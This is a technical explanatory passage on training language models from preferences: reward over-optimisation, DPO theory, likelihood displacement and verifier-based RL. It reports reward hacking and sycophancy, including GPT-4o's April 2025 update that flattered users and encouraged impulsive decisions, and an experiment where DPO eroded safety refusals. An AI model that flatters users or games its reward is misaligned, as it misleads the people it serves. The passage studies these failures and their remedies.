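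When the labels don't show a clear difference between two checkpoints, the one closer to the reference policy is usually the better choice. Here, 7 per cent of its responses contain flattery, compared with 16 per cent for the other checkpoint. The developer would notice this trend in flattery sooner by reading a hundred responses from each checkpoint than by comparing win rates. The highest of several noisy win rates is probably inflated by luck, so the developer should measure the chosen checkpoint again on new prompts before quoting a figure.

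Gao's results offer a way to save labels. If the peak depends little on policy size, a developer can find it with a small policy and use the same KL divergence as a first guess for a larger one, provided the reward model and the algorithm stay the same. The evidence comes from two policy sizes, so the developer would still need to check the guess.

All of this works only if the fresh labels are better than the old ones. If the new raters favour flattery as much as the learned reward predicts, the policy at $\beta = 0.5$ wins 87 per cent of comparisons with the reference policy instead of 35 per cent, and the developer sees no reason to stop.

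### GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI had a problem of this kind with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. It released an update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. On 27 April OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

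OpenAI published two explanations. The earlier and shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

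In the running example, changing the weights can do this without any signal getting worse. Let the true utility stand for the main signal and the learned reward for user feedback. With equal weights, D's combined score is 1.5, below A's 2, and A remains the best response however small $\beta$ is. If user feedback gets 70 per cent of the weight, D's score rises to 2.5 and D, the flattering response, becomes the best.

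Before the release, some expert testers who tried the model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and the new version seemed popular in a trial with a small number of users. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, although the company had researchers working on related problems. OpenAI released the model based on the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because, like the new reward signal, it relied on users' immediate reactions.

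Afterwards OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good. It also promised to give more weight to testing by hand, try some updates on volunteers first, and focus more on long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

We have only OpenAI's account of the cause. The company published no reward curves and no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the thumbs signal is a likely but unproven contributor. The episode also differs from Gao's experiment, in which policies exploited errors in a proxy's imitation of its gold standard. With GPT-4o, part of the problem was probably that users' clicks accurately recorded what they liked at that moment.

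### How far the remedies go

The KL penalty is the standard protection, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. The penalty also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores at a given distance. They caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings. In the running example, no value of $\beta$ gives an expected utility above 1.00 with the faulty reward, whereas optimising the true utility gives 1.35 at $\beta = 1$.

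Ensembles can reduce errors in the scores themselves. The developer trains several reward models and trusts a response less when they disagree about it, for instance by using the lowest score. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes this kind of uncertainty estimate as a practical direction. Suppose two reward models agree about A, B and C, but one gives D a 4 and the other a −1. Taking the lower score removes the error. If they give D a 4 and a 3, the lower score still ranks D first. Expected utility at $\beta = 0.5$ is then 1.13 instead of −0.13, but at $\beta = 0.25$ it is −0.19. Reward models that share a base model and a set of labels will often make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues conclude in the title of their 2023 paper, which Aouad and colleagues cite, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate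 reward hacking".

Refreshing the labels has the clearest rationale of the four remedies. The developer periodically pauses optimisation, collects comparisons of the current policy's responses, and retrains the reward model. In the example, about 300 of 1,000 pairs sampled from the policy at $\beta = 1$ contain D, against about 20 from the reference policy, so optimisation has produced the data needed to correct the error. Gao and colleagues project from their PPO formula that dividing a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\log k$ to the gold score. They calculated this gain rather than measuring it, assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and it does not address the part of the shortfall that comes from noise. Fresh labels also reflect the raters' tastes. ChatGPT's thumbs data came from its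 actual users, and OpenAI believes that the data probably made matters worse.

Length control addresses one common fault, overlong answers. Gao and colleagues mention seeing optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones, and the RLHF Book lists length bias among the known difficulties of RLHF. The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for each token from the reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists another current remedy, ODIN, which splits the reward into components so that training can leave out the one that encourages hacking. Both methods require the developer to know already which feature the policy exploits, and limiting length does not address flattery. A length penalty can also remove something people want. A is longer than B because it explains the answer, so a penalty that takes one point more from A than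 from B would cancel the whole value of the explanation.

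## Fitting the policy directly to comparisons: DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a stored set of comparisons and needs only the policy and the reference policy, whereas PPO samples from the policy throughout training and usually keeps four networks in memory. DPO starts from the same objective and the same Bradley–Terry assumption as RLHF, but it reaches the same policy only under conditions that real training doesn't fully meet.

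### The derivation

The derivation begins with the formula for the optimal policy $\pi_r$, solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

$Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Subtracting the reward of the rejected response $y_l$ from that of the preferred response $y_w$ therefore cancels $\beta\log Z(x)$:

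$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The right-hand side contains only probabilities that a language model can compute. DPO puts the network being trained, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi_r$ and makes the observed choices as likely as possible:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big], \qquad \hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

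This is the loss for a reward model, with the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ in place of a separate network's score. The policy is optimal for its implicit reward by construction, so DPO needs no reinforcement learning stage.

In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy's implicit rewards for A, B, C and D are 0.98, −0.02, −1.02 and −2.02. Each is the true utility minus 1.02, so the differences are exactly right. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward differs from the implicit reward of some policy only by a constant for each prompt. Comparisons cannot determine that constant, and DPO fixes it by requiring the policy's probabilities to add up to one.

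### The weight on each pair

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(y_l) - \hat r_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\Big].$$

As with a reward model, a pair's weight is the probability that the policy currently gives to the opposite choice, here multiplied by $\beta$. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, 73 of them prefer A, and $\beta = 1$. At the start every comparison has a weight of 0.5, so the 73 votes for A outweigh the 27 for B. Once the policy predicts a 73 per cent win rate, each vote for A has a weight of 0.27 and each vote for B a weight of 0.73, so the two sides cancel and the ratio of A's probability to B's stops changing. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) states the general rule that a small step makes a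 response more likely when its true win rate exceeds the one the policy implies.

Without the weight, the 73 votes would outnumber the 27 at every step, and the ratio would keep growing. Rafailov and colleagues tried leaving the weight out and found that this could make the language model degenerate.

### When DPO and RLHF agree

DPO and RLHF reach the same policy, given unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, if the policy network can represent the optimum, the comparisons cover every response the policy might give, and raters choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes. For the two to match, RLHF's reward model must also be able to represent the true reward. Most other DPO theory is about what happens when one of these conditions fails.

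### Comparisons that leave responses out

Suppose every comparison in the data is between A (correct and explained) and B (correct without working), and A wins 73 per cent of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is lowest whenever $\pi(A)/\pi(B) = (0.20/0.30)\times e = 1.81$. The optimal policy has this ratio, but so does a policy that gives D, the wrong but flattering answer, 90 per cent of the time, A 6.4 per cent and B 3.6 per cent. Both policies therefore minimise the loss, although the second has an expected utility of −0.74.

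The DPO loss never measures the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicitly built into DPO through the reference policy, which is true of the exact solution when the data cover everything. The flattering policy here has a KL divergence of 3.90 from the reference policy and scores −4.64 on the original objective, compared with 1.02 for the optimum.

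A reward model fitted to the same data would have no information about C and D either, but RLHF applies the KL penalty to the responses the policy actually generates. Suppose the reward model scored A at 1 and both B and C at 0. It would have to score D at 7.1 for the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ to flatter users 90 per cent of the time. A moderate error in the score of an unseen response would do much less damage.

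The loss allows the flattering policy, but gradient descent may not find it. If the policy had a separate logit for each response, every update would raise A's logit and lower B's by the same amount, leaving C's and D's unchanged. Training would end at about (0.33, 0.18, 0.48, 0.01), with an expected utility of 0.82. In a real network, responses share parameters, so raising A's logit and lowering B's also moves C's and D's, and the comparisons do not control in which direction.

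### Why preferred responses become less likely

The probability of the preferred responses often falls during DPO training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The loss permits it because the gap between the preferred and rejected responses can widen while both become less likely. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) finds that the lost probability shifts towards responses outside the data.

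Some displacement is correct, because even the optimal policy can make a preferred response less likely. In the running example, B beats C in 73 per cent of comparisons, yet the optimal policy lowers B's probability slightly, from 0.300 to 0.293, because it gives more to A. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports an argument that a fall in the probability of preferred responses is inevitable. If the preferred responses follow the same distribution as the reference policy's own, their average log-probability changes by $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which is never positive. This condition roughly holds after SFT on the preferred responses, but it does not hold in general. For pairs of different responses sampled from the reference policy in the running example, the optimal policy raises the average log-probability of the preferred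 response by 0.21.

Razin and colleagues studied the simplest case they could construct, in which each prompt contained a statement and the model replied with a single token indicating agreement or disagreement. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

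| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure"; Maybe, No, Never |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no"; yes, Yeah |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space; Yes |

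The first row is harmless, since the answer still means yes. In the other three rows, where the two tokens have similar meanings, some probability went to tokens with the opposite meaning.

This happens because of how a language model computes its logits. It turns the text so far into a vector and takes the inner product of that vector with another vector for each token. DPO moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's, so whatever the two have in common cancels. For example, suppose No is preferred to Never, and the token vectors are (1, 0) for No, (1, 1) for Never and (−1, −1) for Yes. No's vector minus Never's is (0, −1). Moving the text's vector one unit in that direction leaves No's logit unchanged, lowers Never's by 1 and raises Yes's by 1. No therefore loses probability to Yes, even though Yes isn't in any of the comparisons.

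For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. They add up the model's internal vectors along each response in a pair, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on subsets of 512 pairs with different scores. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell. Edit distance did not predict the fall.

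Their most worrying experiment used two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests. For each request, the researchers sampled two responses and marked refusals as preferable to compliance, using a reward model to break ties. In more than 70 per cent of pairs both responses were refusals, so DPO mostly trained the models to prefer one refusal to another. On the training prompts, DPO lowered the refusal rate from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. Adding an SFT term on the preferred responses prevented the drop. Keeping only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate further. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that displacement may often be benign in general instruction following, where DPO usually improves results.

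DPO has less room for error in mathematics, because few responses to a problem are correct. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites four studies in which DPO tended to worsen models' maths and reasoning.

Another proposed cause is the squeezing effect. After two responses diverge, the rejected one contains tokens in contexts that the preferred one never reaches, so training lowers the probabilities of those tokens with nothing to offset it. Lowering a token's log-probability raises the other logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most likely alternative gains most. The effect is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely.

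Displacement also tends to continue once it starts. In the experiments of *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.63 per cent of the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. The paper's alternative, SquaredPO, pulls harder towards the reference policy as a preferred response loses probability, and reduced this figure to 4.21 per cent.

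### A policy that cannot represent the optimum

Rafailov and colleagues' derivation assumes the policy can be any distribution, but a real network can represent only some distributions. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the implicit reward closest to the true one among those the network can represent, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. The resulting policy can be worse than it was before DPO, even with unlimited comparisons.

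Their example has a best, a middle and a worst response, with rewards 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, so it can favour the best response only at the expense of the middle one. It starts at $\theta = 0$, with all three equally likely. Gopalan and colleagues' proof assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near its start and allows a linear approximation. The reversal also occurs at $\beta = 1$, where these are the exact solutions:

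| Training | $\theta$ | Probability of best response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33% | 1.00 |
| DPO, middle against worst only | 1.00 | 9% | 0.85 |
| DPO, all three pairs equally often | −0.43 | 48% | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | −1.00 | 67% | 1.42 |

In the second row, DPO correctly learns that the middle response beats the worst, but it can only fit this preference by raising $\theta$, which makes the best response less likely. RLHF avoids this mistake because its second stage optimises the policy's expected reward directly. The reference policy gives each response a probability of one third, so the failure does not come from a starting policy that gives some responses too little probability.

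Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every training response, with a penalty meant to stop these numbers from changing the RLHF solution. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects. Accuracy was 25.4 per cent before this training, 27.1 after DPO and 39.3 after AuxDPO.

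It is less clear that misspecification explains this gain. A model with billions of parameters and far fewer training responses can usually fit almost any set of rewards on those responses, so the conflict in the three-response example need not arise in the training data. The added numbers may help in some other way, perhaps by absorbing noisy labels.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, also consider a limited reward model. They judge each method by expected true reward minus the KL penalty, and assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation.

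| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Either may be better |

If both are limited in the same way, so that the possible reward models match the possible implicit rewards, the two methods tie again.

A policy is more likely than a reward model of the same size to lack the capacity it needs, because even a simple reward can require a complicated policy. The reward model only has to score a finished response, but the policy must give the right probability to the first token, which depends on the reward of every possible continuation and on how likely each one is under the reference policy.

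Shi and colleagues use this to argue that DPO also needs more data. In a two-token task whose reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features, a reward model's error after $n$ comparisons can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least of order $d/n$ once $n$ is roughly $d^2$ or more. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, these rates differ by a factor of about 14, ignoring constants. But the better rate needs an estimator that limits how many features it uses, and such an estimator is generally impractical to compute. The estimator they can compute efficiently is only guaranteed a rate of $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is worse than $d/n$ at those sample sizes. Their small experiments are more direct evidence. With a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model and 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, an explicit reward model beat DPO's implicit reward as data became scarcer.

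### Preferences that are nearly certain

The Bradley–Terry model can also describe the raters inaccurately. Disagreement between raters affects both DPO and RLHF, but preferences that look unanimous are a particular problem for DPO. If A beats C in every comparison, no finite reward gap fits the 100 per cent win rate. The weight on the pair shrinks as the gap grows but never reaches zero, so the loss keeps pushing C's probability towards zero. This happens at any $\beta$, and the KL penalty no longer limits how far the policy moves from the reference. Most real pairs have only one label, so a flexible enough policy can fit nearly every preference as if it were certain. A reward model trained on such data would have the same problem in principle, but if its training stops at finite scores, the KL penalty in the next stage still limits the policy.

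Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) in 2023 to deal with this. IPO replaces the logistic loss with a squared one:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

The gap now has a target, and the loss pulls it back if it overshoots. For a single pair with win rate $w$, the best gap in implicit reward is $w - 1/2$, so even a unanimous preference gives a target of only one half. In effect, IPO takes the reward to be the probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the target for a unanimous preference multiplies the odds of A against C by $e^5$, or about 148. Razin and colleagues observed likelihood displacement with IPO as well.

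KTO (2024) keeps DPO's implicit reward but assumes that people judge single responses as good or bad relative to a reference point, which is the policy's average implicit reward. It also assumes that people become less sensitive to further changes as gains and losses grow. SimPO (2024) removes the reference policy and defines the reward as $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token. It trains the preferred response's reward to exceed the other's by a fixed margin. If A and C had the same length, C would begin with a higher reward than A under SimPO because the model writes it more often.

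### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO can also over-optimise, because it still fits a reward to imperfect data. If the comparisons imply the faulty scores used earlier, with 4 for D, DPO's exact solutions are the same as RLHF's, and utility falls in the same way once $\beta$ is too small.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed a slight decline in win rate late in their dialogue training and asked whether over-optimisation was the cause. The refusal experiment is clearer evidence of over-optimisation. The researchers were training only for refusals, yet refusals became much rarer even as DPO's loss improved and the policy fitted the stated preferences more closely. Neither study measures how quality changes with KL divergence the way Gao and colleagues did for reward models, so they do not show where quality usually peaks.

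### Running DPO

The developer samples pairs of responses from the model that will serve as the reference policy and has people label them. If the pairs come from another model, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, to bring the reference policy closer to the data. Pairs with nearly the same content, especially two refusals or two wrong answers, are the most likely to cause displacement, and the developer can remove them by hand or by CHES score. Random pairs will contain few examples of rare failures such as D, so deliberately adding some comparisons with them would help, but not too many, since pushing down very unlikely responses causes squeezing.

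Each pair's log-probabilities under the reference policy never change, so the developer can compute them once and store them. Wang and colleagues used a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, batches of 128 and $\beta = 0.01$. Rafailov and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5 on a task with a known reward. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) describe $\beta$ values of 0.1 to 0.2 as standard, but use 0.001 to 0.1 for long chains of reasoning.

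The right $\beta$ depends on length because log-probabilities add up over tokens. At $\beta = 0.1$, fitting a 73 per cent win rate requires a log-ratio gap of 10, which is only 0.05 per token over 200 tokens. The same change per token over 8,000 tokens would produce a gap of 400 and an implicit reward difference of 40. The pair's weight would then be practically zero. At $\beta = 0.001$ the difference would be 0.4, and the pair would still affect training.

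During training, the developer should plot the average log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses separately, on held-out pairs, as well as the margin between them, which can mislead on its own. *ACPO* (2026), which trains models on images and text, reports that the margin under DPO grew to about 27, but almost all of that came from the rejected responses, whose implicit reward fell to −25. The implicit reward of the preferred responses rose at first and then declined to about +2. That is still above the starting value of zero, so the preferred responses remained more likely than under the reference policy, and this is not yet displacement by Razin and colleagues' definition. The decline is a warning, however, and this is a good time to save a checkpoint.

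If the log-ratios of the preferred responses fall below zero, the developer can't tell from the stored pairs what is replacing those responses. DPO doesn't sample from the policy, so the developer has to do so separately, perhaps drawing a few hundred responses at each checkpoint. The developer can also use these samples to estimate the KL divergence from the reference policy, and people can compare them with the reference policy's responses to decide when to stop training.

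## Writing the reward as a program

SFT, reward models and DPO all infer a reward from what people wrote or chose. In RLVR, the developer defines the reward by writing a program, called the verifier. This requires no comparisons, and the score has no sampling error and doesn't change when the policy starts producing responses that used to be rare. The faulty reward model in the running example gave D (wrong but flattering) a score of 4 because the comparisons rarely included it. A program that compares the final answer with an answer key gives D a score of 0.

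### What a program can check

RLVR is possible only when a program can cheaply test some property of a good response.

| Task | What the program checks | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Maths with a definite answer | The final answer equals the key, within a tolerance or after algebraic simplification | The working |
| Programming | The code passes a set of tests | Behaviour that no test covers |
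| Formal proof | Every step follows from the rules of a proof language | Whether the formal statement means what its writer intended |
| Outlining an object in an image | The outline overlaps a reference outline by, say, 90 per cent | Small errors at the edges |
| Structured output | The response follows a required format | The content |

Maths verifiers need to accept equivalent answers because an exact text match would reject 0.5 when the answer key contains 1/2. Most verifiers give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, but Wu and colleagues, in their survey of reinforcement learning in vision, also allow several grades. For example, a developer could give a program partial credit for each test it passes.

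Proof assistants, such as Lean and Isabelle, are the strictest of these checkers because they verify the working as well as the conclusion. However, someone must translate the theorem into the assistant's language, and the model must write its proof in that language. An ordinary prose proof has no final answer to match, so RLVR cannot use much of written mathematics, as Wang, Gao and Ke (2025) point out in *Masked-and-Reordered Self-Supervision for Reinforcement Learning from Verifiable Rewards*. They propose hiding formulas in existing solutions, or shuffling the steps, and rewarding the model for restoring the original. Adding this stage before ordinary RLVR raised the average accuracy of two small models on four maths benchmarks by about 10 per cent in relative terms. This reward measures agreement with an existing solution, so it is closer to imitation than to checking a proof.

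### GRPO on a group of eight

One step of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value network, goes like this:

1. Sample a group of $G$ responses to each question from the current policy.
2. Run the verifier on each response to get rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward $\bar r$ from each reward and divide by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$. This gives the advantage

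$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \delta},$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

4. Assign $\hat A_i$ to every token of response $i$, and update the policy with PPO's clipped objective.

The original version also has a KL penalty, which it adds to the loss instead of subtracting from the reward. For each token, it estimates the divergence as $q - \log q - 1$, where $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ is the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two policies. This estimate is never negative. For samples from $\pi_\theta$, $q$ averages 1, so the first and last terms cancel on average, leaving $-\log q$, whose average is the KL divergence.

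Suppose three of eight responses are correct. The mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.625/0.484 = +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.375/0.484 = −0.77. The advantages in every group add up to zero.

| Correct out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
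| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so if a correct solution includes a mistake that the model later fixes, GRPO makes both the mistake and the correction more likely.

As the table shows, a question contributes no policy gradient when all eight responses fail or all eight pass, because every reward then equals the mean. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, this happens with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. That is less than 1 per cent at $p = 0.5$, but 43 per cent at $p = 0.1$ and 92 per cent at $p = 0.01$. It is also 92 per cent at $p = 0.99$, so as the model improves, more of the easy questions stop being useful. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the difficult questions, from which the model could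 learn most, are the least likely to produce any gradient.

### Corrections for length and variance

GRPO's original loss divides each response's contribution by its length. With an advantage of −0.77, each token of a wrong response gets a weight of −0.00077 if the response has 1,000 tokens but only −0.00019 if it has 4,000. This smaller penalty per token can encourage the model to ramble when it is likely to be wrong. The policy gradient derived earlier contains no such division, because the log-probability of a response is a sum over tokens. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) credits a variant, Dr. GRPO, with finding and removing this bias. In practice, the developer divides by a fixed number, such as the maximum length. Another variant, DAPO, averages over all the tokens in a group, so that each token counts equally.

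Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. A group with one correct response in eight has a standard deviation of 0.33, against 0.5 for an evenly split group, so the division magnifies its advantages about one and a half times as much. With one correct response in 64, it magnifies them about four times as much. The best policy for any single question stays the same, but all the questions share the network's parameters, and the division gives very easy and very hard questions extra influence over them. Dr. GRPO omits the division, so in a group with three correct responses out of eight, each correct response has an advantage of +0.625 and each incorrect one −0.375.

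DAPO also handles groups with no contrast, by sampling again until a group contains a success. According to Yan and colleagues, this can triple the computation on average. In each update, DAPO lets a token's probability rise by a larger proportion than it can fall. With the usual limit of 20 per cent, a token with a probability of 0.01 can reach only 0.012, so raising the upper limit mainly helps rare tokens.

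### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known demonstration of RLVR is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in their *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. They applied GRPO to a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without any SFT, because they suspected that human examples of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The prompt told the model to write its reasoning in one marked section and its answer in another. Fixed rules rewarded accuracy and following this format, regardless of the content of the reasoning. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

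On the 2024 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised accuracy to 86.7 per cent. Both figures are well above the average for human competitors. The model's responses also grew steadily longer, with hundreds to thousands of tokens of reasoning, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other methods. At one point in training it began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step, which Guo and colleagues call an "aha moment".

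DeepSeek interprets the longer responses as the model learning to think for longer. This is plausible, since accuracy rose at the same time. But if DeepSeek divided the loss by response length, as the original GRPO does, some of the growth may have come from the smaller per-token penalty on long wrong answers.

The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, the two main languages of the base model's training data. The model was also weak at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek later built DeepSeek-R1 by adding demonstrations and further training to this approach, and comparing the two models shows how much the verifier had left out. R1-Zero and R1 are almost equal on AIME, at 77.9 and 79.8 per cent, but on the instruction-following benchmarks IFEval and AlpacaEval 2.0, R1-Zero scored only 46.6 and 24.7, against 83.3 and 87.6 for R1.

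### A verifier in the running example

Suppose a program gives 1 to A (correct and explained) and B (correct without working), and 0 to C (wrong) and D. The optimal policies for this reward are as follows.

| $\beta$ | A | B | C | D | Pass rate | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.490 | 0.010 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.292 | 0.439 | 0.264 | 0.005 | 73% | 1.02 |
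| 0.5 | 0.352 | 0.528 | 0.117 | 0.002 | 88% | 1.23 |
| 0.25 | 0.393 | 0.589 | 0.018 | <0.001 | 98% | 1.37 |
| Towards 0 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 1.40 |

Expected utility rises all the way down the table, whereas it collapsed with the faulty reward model. It still can't exceed 1.40, even though a policy that always gave A would score 2. The factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ is the same for A and B, so they keep the 2 to 3 ratio they had under the reference policy. In the limit, the optimal policy is the reference policy restricted to responses that pass. SFT on filtered samples converged to the same policy in the earlier example.

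The KL divergence from the reference policy never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69, because half of the reference policy's responses already pass. A large move away from the reference policy is also less risky with a sound verifier than with a learned reward, and many researchers, including Yan and colleagues, omit the KL penalty.

Without it, at $\beta = 0$, every policy that always passes has the highest possible reward, including one that only ever gives B, and which of them the model reaches depends on the course of training. Suppose again that each response has its own logit and the developer takes many small, exact policy-gradient steps. A and B have the same advantage, but each logit's gradient is also proportional to the response's probability, so the logit of B, the more likely response, rises faster. When the pass rate reaches 90 per cent, A's probability has risen from 0.20 to 0.27.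 At a pass rate of 99 per cent, it has fallen to 0.14, and B makes up 85 per cent of the correct answers. Expected utility peaks at about 1.19 and then falls to 1.13, even though the verifier has never made a mistake. In a real network the two responses share parameters, so the drift could favour either one, but training on a model's own samples tends to favour whichever successful response is already common.

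### What pass@k measures

If RLVR only reweights responses that the starting model can already give, it may make a model more reliable without enabling it to solve anything new. Researchers test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. For a problem with success rate $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Suppose a base model solves one problem 30 per cent of the time and another 2 per cent of the time, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 16 to 45 per cent, while average pass@256 falls from over 99 to 50 per cent. Pass@1 matters most to a user who wants one answer, but pass@k is more relevant when a verifier can pick out the successes, as with code and formal proofs. Pass@k also indicates which problems the model could learn from in further training.

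Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem ($k = 1$), but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. Over a separate training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent while pass@256 steadily fell.

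Yue and colleagues also compared which AIME 2024 problems each model solved. The trained model solved almost none that the base model couldn't solve with enough samples. They then measured the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions, and it was similar to the probability of solutions the base model often writes. They ran this second test on only two problems, so it is best treated as an illustration.

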